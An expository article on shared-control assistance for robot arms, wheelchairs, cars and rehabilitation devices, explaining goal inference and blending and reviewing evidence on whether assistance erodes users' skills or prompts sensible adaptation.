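# How shared-control assistance changes its users' habits and skills

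## How a person and a machine share control

In shared control, a person and a machine contribute to the same action at the same time. A robot arm may correct a joystick command while its user is still giving it, and a car may turn the steering wheel along with its driver. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Engineers there were designing robots for space, where signal delays ruled out direct control and the machines were not reliable enough to work alone. The term "shared autonomy" appeared some twenty years later, and the two now overlap so much that Hagenow and colleagues use them interchangeably. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that they reviewed, 49 dealt with assistive robots, more than with any other application. Users of such robots seem to want shared control. *SARI* (2022)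 cites surveys in which disabled adults preferred it both to a robot that does everything and to one that acts only when told.

Most research on shared control measures how well the person and the machine perform together. But using these systems also changes how people handle the controls, how much attention they pay, and sometimes what they can do once the assistance is removed.

### Two bottles and a joystick

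*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a user clearing a table with a robot arm. The user steers the arm by joystick towards the left of two bottles. The right one would be the better choice, perhaps because the left bottle is too heavy for the arm or because the robot's sensors have located the right one more precisely.

Moving a robot arm with a joystick is slow without help. The joystick usually has fewer independent directions of movement than the arm, and users overshoot or push the wrong way. Software could steady the motion and line up the gripper, but it would first have to infer which bottle the user wants. Its only evidence is the joystick input, which is often ambiguous. For example, an arm moving straight ahead from a point between two bottles could be heading for either.

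*Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) divides the standard system into three steps, which the system repeats continually as the arm moves.

It begins by inferring the goal. The system gives each bottle a starting probability, say one half, and revises it after every joystick input by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

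P(goal | all inputs so far) ∝ P(latest input | goal) × P(goal | earlier inputs)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To use the rule it needs a model of the user, which gives the probability of each input for someone who wants the left bottle and for someone who wants the right one. The usual model is a noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) user, who mostly gives inputs that serve the goal and now and then slips:

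P(input | goal) ∝ exp(k × Q(input, goal))

Here Q measures how well an input serves a goal, and k sets how closely the user is assumed to follow Q. The modeled user chooses inputs at random when k = 0 and almost never errs when k is very high.

Suppose the bottles stand 45 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead, and Q is 1 for a push directly at a bottle and 0 for a push at right angles to it. With k = 1, a push at the left bottle is about 2.7 times as likely from a user who wants that bottle as from one who wants the other. The probability that the user wants the left bottle rises from 0.50 to 0.73 after one such push and to 0.88 after a second. With k = 3, the first push alone would raise it to 0.95. A push straight ahead doesn't change the probabilities, because it serves both goals equally well.

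The system then computes a helpful action, either by planning a movement to the more likely bottle or by averaging the best movements to both, weighted by their probabilities. When the bottles are equally likely, the average points straight ahead, which brings the hand closer to both. When the left bottle's probability is 0.73, the average points about 25 degrees to the left.

The last step is blending, or arbitration, which combines the machine's action with the user's:

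executed action = α × machine action + (1 − α) × user action

The number α is the assistance strength. At 0 the user alone controls the arm, and at 1 the machine alone does. Papers use different letters, and some use theirs for the user's share of control instead. Aronson and Short, for example, call the user's share γ, so their γ of 0.8 is an α of 0.2.

The effect of α on the user is clearest when the user's and the machine's commands conflict. Suppose the user pushes left at 10 centimetres a second while the machine, heading for the right-hand bottle, commands 10 centimetres a second to the right. At α = 0.2, the combined command is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10, or 6 centimetres a second to the left.

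| Assistance strength (α) | Sideways motion of the hand | Push needed to move left at 5 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 cm/s to the left | 8.75 cm/s |
| 0.5 | none | 20 cm/s |
| 0.8 | 6 cm/s to the right | 65 cm/s |

The last column assumes that the machine's command stays fixed. For the same modest movement to the left, the user then has to push more than seven times as hard at α = 0.8 as at α = 0.2, which may be more than the joystick allows. In a working system, the machine also uses each push to infer the user's goal, so enough pushing to the left raises the probability of the left bottle until the machine's own command changes direction. The user therefore affects the arm both directly, through the blend, and indirectly, through the machine's estimate of the goal. The indirect effect remains even at α = 1, a setting that Aronson and Short call guided autonomy.

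### How the design developed

*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) gave the field its common description. Earlier robots had taken over near the target, held the user's hand to a set path, or pulled it towards the goal as if by a magnetic field. Dragan and Srinivasa treated all of these as the same operation, in which the robot predicts what the user wants and then blends its own commands with the user's. The methods differ in how they set α, the blending weight.

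They had tested two such rules on a robot called HERB in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012). Both made α depend on confidence, which grew as the hand came nearer to the predicted target. A "timid" rule raised α with confidence but capped it so that the user never lost control. An "aggressive" rule gave the machine control as soon as confidence passed a low threshold. Eight students reached for objects under both rules, and in half the tasks the experimenters made the robot head for the wrong object. A wrong target added about 30 seconds on average, and more under the aggressive rule. On hard tasks with the right target, every participant was faster with aggressive help. Some said they stopped trusting the aggressive mode after seeing the robot make a mistake. Eight people are too few to fix a best value of α, but the pattern fits the table above, in that strong help increases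 both the benefit of a correct guess and the harm of a wrong one.

A system that predicts a single goal gives the user little help while the bottles are equally likely, because its confidence is low. Yet moving forward would serve either choice. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) had the robot assist for all the goals at once. The exact calculation, which would allow for everything the system might later learn about the goal, is intractable, so hindsight optimisation scores each possible action as if the true goal would become known one moment later. The system works out the remaining cost of the action for each goal, weights the costs by the goals' current probabilities, adds them up, and moves in the direction that lowers the total. Because it assumes the goal is about to become known, the robot never makes a movement just to test what the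 user wants.

Ten people with experience in robotics used this system, which relies on hindsight optimisation, and a version of Dragan and Srinivasa's to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the new system and gave less joystick input, but they leaned towards the older one. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferring the older method) to 7 (preferring the new one), though the difference was not statistically significant in so small a group. One participant agreed that the new system was faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

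The three steps are still in use. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) calls robot decision, goal inference and blending the standard pipeline, although a trained neural network now supplies the robot's movements. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) departs further by training the goal estimate and the assistance together, so that success at the task also shapes the estimate. Users still commonly complain about wrong guesses. In the user study of *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 11 of 12 people preferred the new system to the alternatives. They complained that one alternative "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting with the wrong goal.

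### Sharing control and trading it

In traded control, the person and the machine take turns, so α in the formula is always either 0 or 1. This matters for users because they have periods when their only task is to watch the machine, which they may not do, whereas in shared control they contribute to every movement.

Many machines both share control with a person and take it over. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a wheelchair-mounted arm that its owner steers to the refrigerator every day. After some weeks, the arm's software recognises the opening movements, and α, the weight given to the software's commands, rises towards 1 while the arm pulls the door open. If the owner reaches for something new, α falls back towards 0. The formula describes shared control throughout, but to the owner the later stages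 look much like a handover.

Lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, is shared control as long as the driver and a motor turn the steering wheel together. It becomes traded control if the driver may let go until the car signals the driver to take over. Similarly, a powered wheelchair shares control when it adjusts its user's joystick command to steer around a door frame, and trades control when it drives itself to the kitchen and then returns control to the joystick. Robotics and driving research on shared control have a common origin, and the review *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020) draws on both early work on remote-controlled robots and studies of steering wheels that transmit forces between driver and car.

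Rehabilitation robots also share control, since the patient and the device move the same limb together, but their goal is for the patient to move without the robot, while a wheelchair only has to get its user where they want to go. This difference affects how α should change over time. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a survey, describes systems that raise assistance when a user struggles and lower it when the user does well. This adjustment is a convenience for a wheelchair user, but patients are treated by lowering the assistance as they improve.

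### The assumption that users stay the same

Goal inference usually assumes stationarity, Aronson and Short's term for users giving the same input whether or not the machine is helping them. The assumption enters through the term P(latest input | goal), which designers usually take from a model of how people drive the arm unaided, often one fitted to demonstrations. The system still uses that model to interpret every input when assistance is on.

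In the bottle example above, a user who wants the right bottle has noticed that the arm tends to swing too far right, so she pushes briefly left to brake it. The software treats this as a push toward the left bottle, and one such push raises the probability it assigns to the wrong goal from 0.50 to 0.73. The machine's next command then veers left, she corrects again, and the system treats the correction as more evidence about her goal. Users who ease off and let the assistance guide the arm cause a milder problem, since they supply less evidence of any kind.

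A related problem, which is easier to avoid, arises if the system infers the goal from the arm's actual path. The system's own contribution then counts as evidence, so each movement towards the left bottle makes that bottle seem a likelier goal. To avoid this, Javdani and colleagues computed the probabilities from the user's inputs alone, as did Jonnavittula and Losey. The machine's actions can still influence those inputs, because the user can see the arm move and respond to it.

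Designers have had a good reason to assume that users do not adapt to the system. Without that assumption, the system has to adapt to a person who is adapting to it, and the calculation becomes circular. Designers have also known the assumption's weakness from the start. In *Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa warned that strong help towards a wrong goal would spoil the data a robot uses to learn about its user, because the data would include the user's reaction to the mistake. Javdani and colleagues described a participant who let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object, then closed their paper by admitting that their model ignored adaptation. Later experiments, including Aronson and Short's, have shown that users change their input when help is present. Some designers have now dropped the assumption. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online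 Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) treats the user's behaviour as unknown and possibly changing, and has the system re-estimate it during use.

### What can change in a user

Changes in input are only part of the matter. At least four things about a user can shift, and they need not shift together.

The user's strategy can change. Someone who used to steer the whole way to the bottle may now give one push and wait. Such a strategy shift may be a sensible use of the machine. Attention and reliance can change as well. Reliance is how far the user accepts the machine's contribution, whether or not it is correct, and a user who has stopped looking will accept all of it. Unassisted skill, meaning how well the person does with the assistance switched off, can decline (skill loss) or fail to develop because the machine did the work from the beginning (failure to learn). It can also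 improve if the designer aims for that. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) uses shared control to find out which parts of a task a learner is ready to practise. Finally, the user's goals can change. A person who set out for the left bottle may end up taking the right one because the arm kept going there. Nikolaidis and colleagues include this possibility in their model by letting the user's goal switch to the one the robot is showing. Hagenow and colleagues give the example of a user who drinks more coffee and less tea because the robot is good at making coffee. They add that effects of this sort are "not well understood".

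Assisted performance, meaning how well the person and the machine do together, can stay level or even rise despite all of this. If the machine aims perfectly, the blending formula makes the error in the combined movement equal to the user's error multiplied by (1 − α). If a user's aim worsens from 1 centimetre off to 3, the combined error at α = 0.8 rises from 0.2 to 0.6 centimetres, and a gripper with a centimetre to spare still picks up the bottle. Inattention doesn't affect the result at all as long as the machine is right, so a user who checks every movement does no better than one who looks away. A change of goal can look like improvement, because the right-hand bottle was easier to grasp. Completion times alone are not enough to distinguish a user who steered all the way from one who nudged once and waited.

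The usual experiment is poorly suited to detecting any of this. According to Hagenow and colleagues, researchers mostly measure workload, tracking error, effort, success and completion time, in sessions of less than an hour. Among the studies with more than two participants, the median number was ten. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, ran one of the more careful experiments. Over about 50 minutes, 24 people steered a robot arm to a series of targets at assistance strengths of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, while the researchers recorded movement times, mental workload and trust. The trials at strength 0 show how people performed unaided. But Pan and colleagues gave everyone practice beforehand and varied the order of conditions from person to person, so that learning and order would not distort the comparison. Although this is sound design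 for comparing levels of assistance, it averages out the changes over time that would show how assistance affects its users. Detecting those changes takes other measures, such as testing people without assistance before and after a long period of use.

Researchers and designers interpret changes in users' habits and skills in three ways. One view is that assistance erodes skill, because the machine takes over the practice people need to acquire and keep an ability. Another is that users adapt intelligently, learning the assisted machine as they would any new tool and changing their input to get what they want from it. The third is that since people will adapt in any case, designers should build machines that steer the adaptation towards better habits. This view goes back at least to Dragan and Srinivasa's remark in 2012 that a robot can also train its user.

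## The case that assistance erodes skill

The best-known argument for this view comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. She wrote that designers may automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they still leave those operators the tasks the designers don't know how to automate.

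Long periods of watching an automated plant make operators worse at taking over. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly from one setting to another with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how hard to act and when, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may control the plant like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, which require more skill than routine control. An operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

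Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that nobody could expect later operators to have the same skills. Automation would weaken the older operators' skills and keep their successors from learning them. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. As one remedy, she suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift.

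Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found the same problems in later case studies, even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. Published cases can't show how common the problems are.

Bainbridge's operators work under traded control and have little to do with their hands between emergencies. Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick is busy throughout, but people who hold the erosion view argue that this is practice at a different task from unassisted control. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, explain that physical help changes the dynamics of a task, so people may learn a different task from the one they will face alone. A user who has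 practised only at α = 0.8, for example, has learned how the arm responds when the machine supplies most of the command.

Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Blending can similarly hide a user's decline, as when the gripper still picked up the bottle after its user's aim had worsened.

### How help can get in the way of learning

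People learn movements largely from their mistakes, and assistance makes those mistakes smaller. If that reduces learning, making the mistakes larger should increase it. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe experiments in which a robot exaggerated the curve in stroke survivors' reaching movements. Once the robot stopped applying force, they reached in straighter lines, at least for a while, than they did after training that reduced the curve.

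Assistance can also mislead people about which of their actions worked. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proximal State Nudging* that learners may credit their own wrong input for a good result that the machine produced. The user whose aim has worsened but who still gets the bottle has reason to aim the same way next time. Srivastava and colleagues trained simulated learners to land a spacecraft by trial and reward, with a machine that sometimes substituted its own choice of engine for the learner's. They settled on an α of only 0.1 because higher values did not improve assisted performance and lowered the learners' scores when they flew alone. The effect may be weaker in people, who have more clues than a simulated learner does, such as the feel of a steering wheel turning against their hands.

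Assistance can also reduce the effort people put in. Patients with partial spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when they walked in a stiff robotic gait trainer than when therapists helped them by hand, according to Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer. In another experiment, a robot adjusted its help to stroke patients reaching for targets, and the patients gradually let it do more of the lifting of their arms. Some robots try to prevent this by waiting for the patient to start the movement, but a patient can push just hard enough to trigger the robot and then "ride" it to the end. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer proposed the name "slacking hypothesis" for the idea that robots may hold back recovery by encouraging people to put in less effort or attention.

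In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small. On this account, patients need not decide to slack, and telling them to try harder may not be enough to stop it. He knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the comparison treatment. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a robot that moves patients' legs on a treadmill, with nothing to counter slacking. In the other, a robot moved the wrists of patients who stayed passive. Both results fit the slacking hypothesis. But only two such trials in decades of research suggest that robotic help seldom does worse than the alternatives.

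### The guidance hypothesis

Psychologists had found a similar problem with feedback. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter published the guidance hypothesis in a paper on "knowledge of results", meaning what learners are told after a movement about how well they did. Such feedback helps people correct their errors while they have it. But people who receive a lot of it may come to depend on it and, as *It Pays to Go Off-Track* explains, stop attending to the sight and feel of their own movements. They then don't learn to detect their own errors. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the learners who do best during practice will do worst when the feedback ends.

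A robot that corrects a movement gives more forceful help than verbal feedback does. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994) compared physical guidance with verbal feedback about results. People practised moving a lever to a target with one kind of help, given either at a high rate throughout or less often as practice went on. Everyone then took a retention test of the movement they had practised and a transfer test of a variation on it. Of the four conditions, frequent physical guidance led to the worst retention. Both high-rate conditions led to the least accuracy on the transfer test.

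Shared control at a constant α most resembles the condition with the worst retention, since it gives physical help on every movement. Later experiments with assisted movement had similar results. In *Scheduling scaffolding* (2015), people learned an unfamiliar computer mouse movement with help that was constant, absent, alternating, random or fading. The group with constant help performed better during training than the group with none, but did worst of all the groups in an unassisted test, where the group with fading help did best. Li, Patoğlu and O'Malley (2009) studied shared control itself in *Negative efficacy of fixed gain error reducing shared control for training* and found that a fixed level of error-reducing help made training in a virtual environment less effective.

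*Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification* followed 40 surgical novices over five days as they learned to move a ring along a wire in a simulator. One group trained with a robot pushing them towards the correct path, another with a robot pushing them away from it, and a third with no added force. On the last day, the guided group had the worst combined score for speed and accuracy. The group pushed away from the path improved most over the five days and was still improving at the end.

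The evidence on feedback alone is less consistent. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) found the predicted reversal only with certain laboratory tasks and extensive practice. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people learning to balance improved with feedback on 67% of attempts but not with feedback on every attempt. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, by contrast, people learning to coordinate the joints of one arm did better after constant sound feedback than after half as much. *Augmented feedback for manual wheelchair propulsion technique training* found no significant difference between frequent and fading feedback, and suggested that pushing a wheelchair is much more complex than moving a lever. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* pooled the experiments and found no significant difference between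 immediate tests and tests about a day later, although it is widely accepted that the effect of feedback frequency depends on this delay.

These doubts matter less for a robot arm than for a coach. A learner who knows the size of an error still has to correct it, whereas a blending system corrects it before the learner has fully experienced it. The erosion view rests mainly on the experiments with physical help, which are fewer but have more consistent results.

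### A model of skill under assistance

A small model illustrates what would happen if people learned only from the errors that remain after assistance. Its numbers were chosen for convenience and not fitted to data.

Let u be the user's unassisted skill, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. The error the user would make alone is then 1 − u. If the machine's own command is perfect, blending reduces this to (1 − α)(1 − u), as in the gripper example. After each round of practice, skill changes as follows:

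u(next) = f·u + g·(1 − α)·(1 − u)

Here f is the share of skill a user keeps from one round to the next, and g is how much the user learns from an error. With f = 0.95 and g = 0.3, a user loses 5% of their skill each round and regains some of it by practising.

Skill stops changing when forgetting and learning balance. Setting u(next) equal to u gives:

(1 − f)·u = g·(1 − α)·(1 − u)

The left side is what the user forgets in a round and the right side is what the user learns. Solving for u gives the steady skill:

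u = g(1 − α) / [1 − f + g(1 − α)]

At α = 0.8, for example, g(1 − α) is 0.06, and the steady skill is 0.06 / 0.11, or 0.55.

| Assistance strength (α) | Steady skill | Error with assistance on | Error with assistance off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As α rises from 0 to 0.8, the assisted error falls from 0.14 to 0.09, but the unassisted error rises from 0.14 to 0.45. An experimenter who measured only assisted performance would conclude that the stronger setting was better. The user's loss of skill also reduces the benefit of assistance. If skill had stayed at 0.86, an α of 0.8 would have cut the error by 80%, to 0.03. Because skill declines, the error falls by only 36%.

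When a user with a skill of 0.86 switches on assistance at α = 0.8, the error immediately drops to 0.03. It then rises slowly as the user's skill falls to 0.64 after ten rounds and eventually to 0.55. A short experiment would measure the error while it is still near its lowest. A beginner who starts from zero reaches a skill of 0.85 after ten rounds alone, but only 0.38 after ten rounds at α = 0.8, and never learns anything with full assistance.

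Skill recovers faster than it declines in this model. If the user whose skill has fallen to 0.55 switches the assistance off, five rounds of practice bring it back to 0.82. So the loss would be a nuisance for someone whose first few attempts can be clumsy, but dangerous for Bainbridge's operator, who has to get the first attempt right.

### Where the equation comes from

The model borrows its form from research on how people adapt to unfamiliar forces. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, had ten healthy people walk on a treadmill while a robot pushed the left lower leg upwards during each swing, with a peak force of about 6% of body weight. At first the walkers stepped too high. Over tens of steps, they learned to press down against the push. When the robot suddenly stopped pushing, they showed an after-effect, a temporary error that comes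 from continuing to correct for a force that has gone. Emken and colleagues took this as evidence that the walkers had learned to predict the force. They described the learning with a rule:

u(next) = f·u − g·e

In their rule, u is the force from the walker's muscles and e is the error in the height of the last step. The sign is negative because a step that is too high is corrected by a downward force. The illustration replaces force with skill, and the error in step height with the shortfall left after the machine's correction. The sign becomes positive because a shortfall in skill is made up by more skill.

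Emken and colleagues estimated from an earlier experiment with ten walkers that f averaged 0.76 and g averaged 0.80 newtons per centimetre, though g varied widely from person to person. Because f is below 1, the rule also describes slacking. When the error is zero, the walker's force falls by 24% with each step, and only about a quarter remains after five steps. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* explains such adaptation as a compromise between error and effort. The nervous system keeps testing whether less force is enough, and normally an error soon shows that it isn't, but a robot that removes the error also removes this sign that more force is needed.

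Emken and colleagues tested a second force from the robot, which helped the walker against the push. Their calculations implied that the robot must reduce its help faster than the walker reduces their own effort, or it will end up countering the push for them. They set the robot to keep 90% of its helping force from one step to the next, while the average walker kept 76% of theirs, and tried it on four people. The helping force eventually cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push. All four walkers then lost the after-effects that would have shown they had learned to counter it themselves.

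This is direct evidence that help can replace learning, though from only four healthy people over a few hundred steps. Applying it to skills that people build and lose over months is a large extrapolation. Emken and colleagues themselves asked whether the same equation would still apply if each round represented a training session instead of a single step.

### Learning without errors

The best reply to the erosion view is that people learn from being shown what to do and from reaching situations they couldn't reach alone, as well as from errors. A beginner who crashes at the first bend gets no practice at the second, and a patient who can't open a hand can't learn how an open hand feels. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, who give several such reasons for assistance, quote a stroke patient who told them, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" They add that assistance can also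 make practice safer and allow more of it.

There is also evidence that assistance can help people learn. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* reports that a joystick which physically guided children's hands helped them learn to steer a real wheelchair. The benefit may have come from learning when to begin a turn, which is hard to work out from a crash. Robotic guidance also helped less skilled players learn a pinball game, another task that depends on timing. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe a trial of a hand robot in which stroke patients who had more assistance improved more than those who trained partly unaided. Another trial found no significant difference between a robot that helped patients reach and one that resisted them, although resistance should have worked better if error and effort were all that mattered.

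How the assistance teaches is less clear. Li, Patoglu and O'Malley (*Shared Control for Training in Virtual Environments*, 2006) tested whether error-reducing shared control works by demonstrating a good strategy early in training, and found that demonstration could not account for all of the benefit. Three years later the same researchers reported the negative effect of fixed assistance described above, so even within one line of research, the results depend on how the system assists.

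The model can include this reply by assuming that people also learn from the help itself, at a rate h, so that the learning term becomes [g(1 − α) + hα](1 − u). If h is 0.1, a third of g, the steady skill at α = 0.8 is 0.74 instead of 0.55. If h equals g, assistance makes no difference to skill, and if h is greater than g, assistance improves it. The disagreement is then about whether a person learns more from the help or from the errors it prevents.

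Whether assistance erodes skill probably depends on how good the person already is. In the study of surgical novices, those who strayed furthest from the path at the start gained more from guidance than the others. People who already have a skill know what a good movement looks like and can reach every part of the task alone, so they have less to learn from help, but they still need practice to keep the skill. The erosion view is therefore more convincing as an account of skill loss in experienced people than of failure to learn in beginners. But most of the experiments that support it involve people learning something new. Studies of pilots, drivers and doctors after their assistance ends are a better test of whether experienced people lose skill.

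## The case that users adapt to assistance intelligently

Aronson and Short argue that users come to treat assistance as part of the machine they are operating. Similarly, a driver who switches on cruise control takes a foot off the accelerator and manages the car's speed with buttons, and few people would call that a loss of skill. If they are right, some of the improvement that researchers credit to assistance comes from users who have learned to exploit it.

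Aronson and Short see the user becoming competent at the assisted task. People who hold the erosion view object that the user may one day have to do the original task without assistance.

### A game with three levels of help

In Aronson and Short's first experiment, 24 people used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles drifting around a screen. The ball could cross the window in under a second, which made precise control hard without help. Each person played for 60 seconds at each of three assistance strengths, 0, 0.5 and 1, in an order that varied between people. At full strength, the keys affected the ball only through the machine's estimate of which bubble the player wanted.

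Each increase in assistance raised the number of bubbles popped, by margins far too large to be due to chance. Players pressed the keys for a smaller share of the time at full assistance than at either lower setting. After each round they described their strategies in their own words, and two raters sorted the answers by theme, allowing more than one theme per answer.

| Theme in players' answers (out of 24) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
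|---|---|---|---|
| Specific strategy, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Active control | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Target clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steer in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Follow the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Random control | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The middle column fits the idea of intelligent adaptation best. Many players at α = 0.5 headed for a group of bubbles and left the fine movements to the machine, which was good at them. One "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me". The recorded key presses support these descriptions. Aronson and Short added up how far each player's input turned during a round, and the total fell with each increase in assistance. Aiming at clusters requires fewer changes of direction than aiming at single bubbles.

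These changes came too quickly to be skill loss, since people don't forget how to aim within a minute. Because the order varied, many players also went from more help to less. An experimenter who saw only the key presses at α = 0.5 might have concluded that the players had become less precise, when they had just stopped doing work the machine did for them.

### Help aimed at the wrong places

The second experiment tested whether people could adapt to assistance that worked against them. Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of sweets, which they could keep if they succeeded. The software had no information about the cups. It assisted towards three arbitrary points that formed a triangle around them, so it tended to pull the arm away from the cup the user wanted.

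Thirty people made four attempts at α = 0.5, then four more at a level based on how well they had done. The easier level also halved the arm's speed, and the harder one raised it by 50%.

| Attempts | α | People | Successful grasps | Average time of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.5 | 30 | 42 of 120 (35%) | 29.9 s |
| Last four, easier | 0.2 | 16 | 61 of 64 (95%) | 10.6 s |
| Last four, unchanged | 0.5 | 9 | 16 of 36 (44%) | 14.9 s |
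| Last four, harder | 0.8 | 5 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 26.4 s |

Everyone succeeded at least once. Aronson and Short measured learning by comparing the first two attempts at each level with the last two. Thirteen people had one more success in the later attempts, thirteen had the same number and four had one fewer. The average gain was 0.3 successes (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56).

That gain is weak evidence that users adapted to the assistance. The participants had not practiced beforehand, so they were also learning to use the joystick and judge the arm's position, and they would probably have improved without assistance. Some had also watched other people's attempts while they waited. Their accounts of what they did are stronger evidence. One began by moving the arm about to see how it responded, which a goal-inference system could easily misclassify as an attempt to reach something.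 Several looked for a position where the arm would stay put above a cup before they lowered it. One reported that the arm then held its place well enough that "I didn't need to touch the analog stick".

Both experiments used simple tasks and lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and most participants were students, many in technical subjects. Aronson and Short acknowledge that people may not adapt so well to complex systems. They also did not test whether using the assistance changed what people could do without it, so their results show that strategy shifts can be sensible, but not that people keep their unassisted skill.

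### What the user is really steering

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) explains mathematically the steady positions that people found over the cups. It analyses assistance as a system with inputs and outputs, which makes it possible to study the assistance without assuming how its users behave.

Their analysis treats goal inference as an integrator, meaning that it keeps a running total of the user's input. The two bottles from the earlier example show why. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that the user wants the left bottle. With k = 1, and with the directions to the bottles held fixed for simplicity, Bayes' rule reduces to addition:

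L(next) = L + 1 after a push to the left, or L − 1 after a push to the right

After 20 pushes to the left, L is 20 and the system gives the left bottle a probability of almost 1. If the user then changes her mind, that probability is still above 0.99 after 15 pushes to the right, and it takes 20 to bring it down to one half. At ten readings a second, the machine works against her for two seconds. She may conclude that it is ignoring her, although it is registering every push.

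Aronson and Short propose a "leaky" version, in which old evidence fades. Suppose the system multiplies L by 0.8 before adding each new push. L can then never exceed 5, which still corresponds to a probability of 0.993. Four pushes to the right are enough to make the right bottle more likely. However, the system's estimate of the goal also becomes less certain whenever the user pauses.

Assistance also limits what the user can make the machine do at any moment. If the user and the machine can each command the same top speed, at any α above 0.5 no command from the user can stop the hand while the machine is moving it at full speed. The user can stop it only by changing the machine's estimate of the goal. The five people who grasped cups at α = 0.8 in the walkway must therefore have steered partly by changing that estimate, whether or not they could have explained it.

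In a simplified setting, Aronson and Short show that the assistance draws the hand into the convex hull of the goals, the area that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. From outside this area, every goal lies roughly inwards, but inside it the pulls towards different goals can cancel out, and the hand rests where they do. A push then changes the goals' probabilities, which moves the resting point, and the hand follows. The cups stood inside the triangle of false goals, so a user could find a resting point above one of them, although the designers had not intended any resting points.

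If an assisted machine really is a new machine, people should find it harder at first and easier with practice. Some evidence suggests that they do. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), most users with limited upper-limb mobility found a shared-control arm strenuous at first but viewed it more favorably after a short training period. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of people operating two robot arms remotely, reports that both assisted groups initially had a higher mental and physical workload than the unassisted group. It attributes the extra workload to friction that can last until the operator adapts to the assistant.

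### Which ability matters

Trainee surgeons who practise with guidance will eventually have to operate without it, but someone with a severe spinal cord injury may never need to steer a robot arm unassisted, and could not lift a cup without the arm anyway. Steering the arm unassisted can also be very slow. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cites an expert user of a robot arm who said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. Such a person could reasonably accept losing some skill at manual control in order to eat sooner.

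The World Health Organization's classification of disability, the ICF, distinguishes capacity from performance. Dietitians Australia's *ICF Model Overview* defines capacity as the highest level of functioning that a person is likely to reach in a standard test setting, and performance as what the person does at home, at work and in the community. Unassisted skill resembles capacity, but people generally get an assistive robot to improve their performance, so a user with low capacity and high performance may simply have a robot that works as intended.

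Some disability scholars also question independence as the goal. *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (Bennett, Brady and Branham, 2018) proposed interdependence as a complement to it. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of a powered wheelchair, whose user depends on paved roads, electricity and maintenance to move about "independently". It also cites research in which wheelchair users sometimes preferred a carer's help because using a device wasn't worth the effort. On this reasoning, a test that removes all assistance holds disabled people to a standard that others rarely have to meet.

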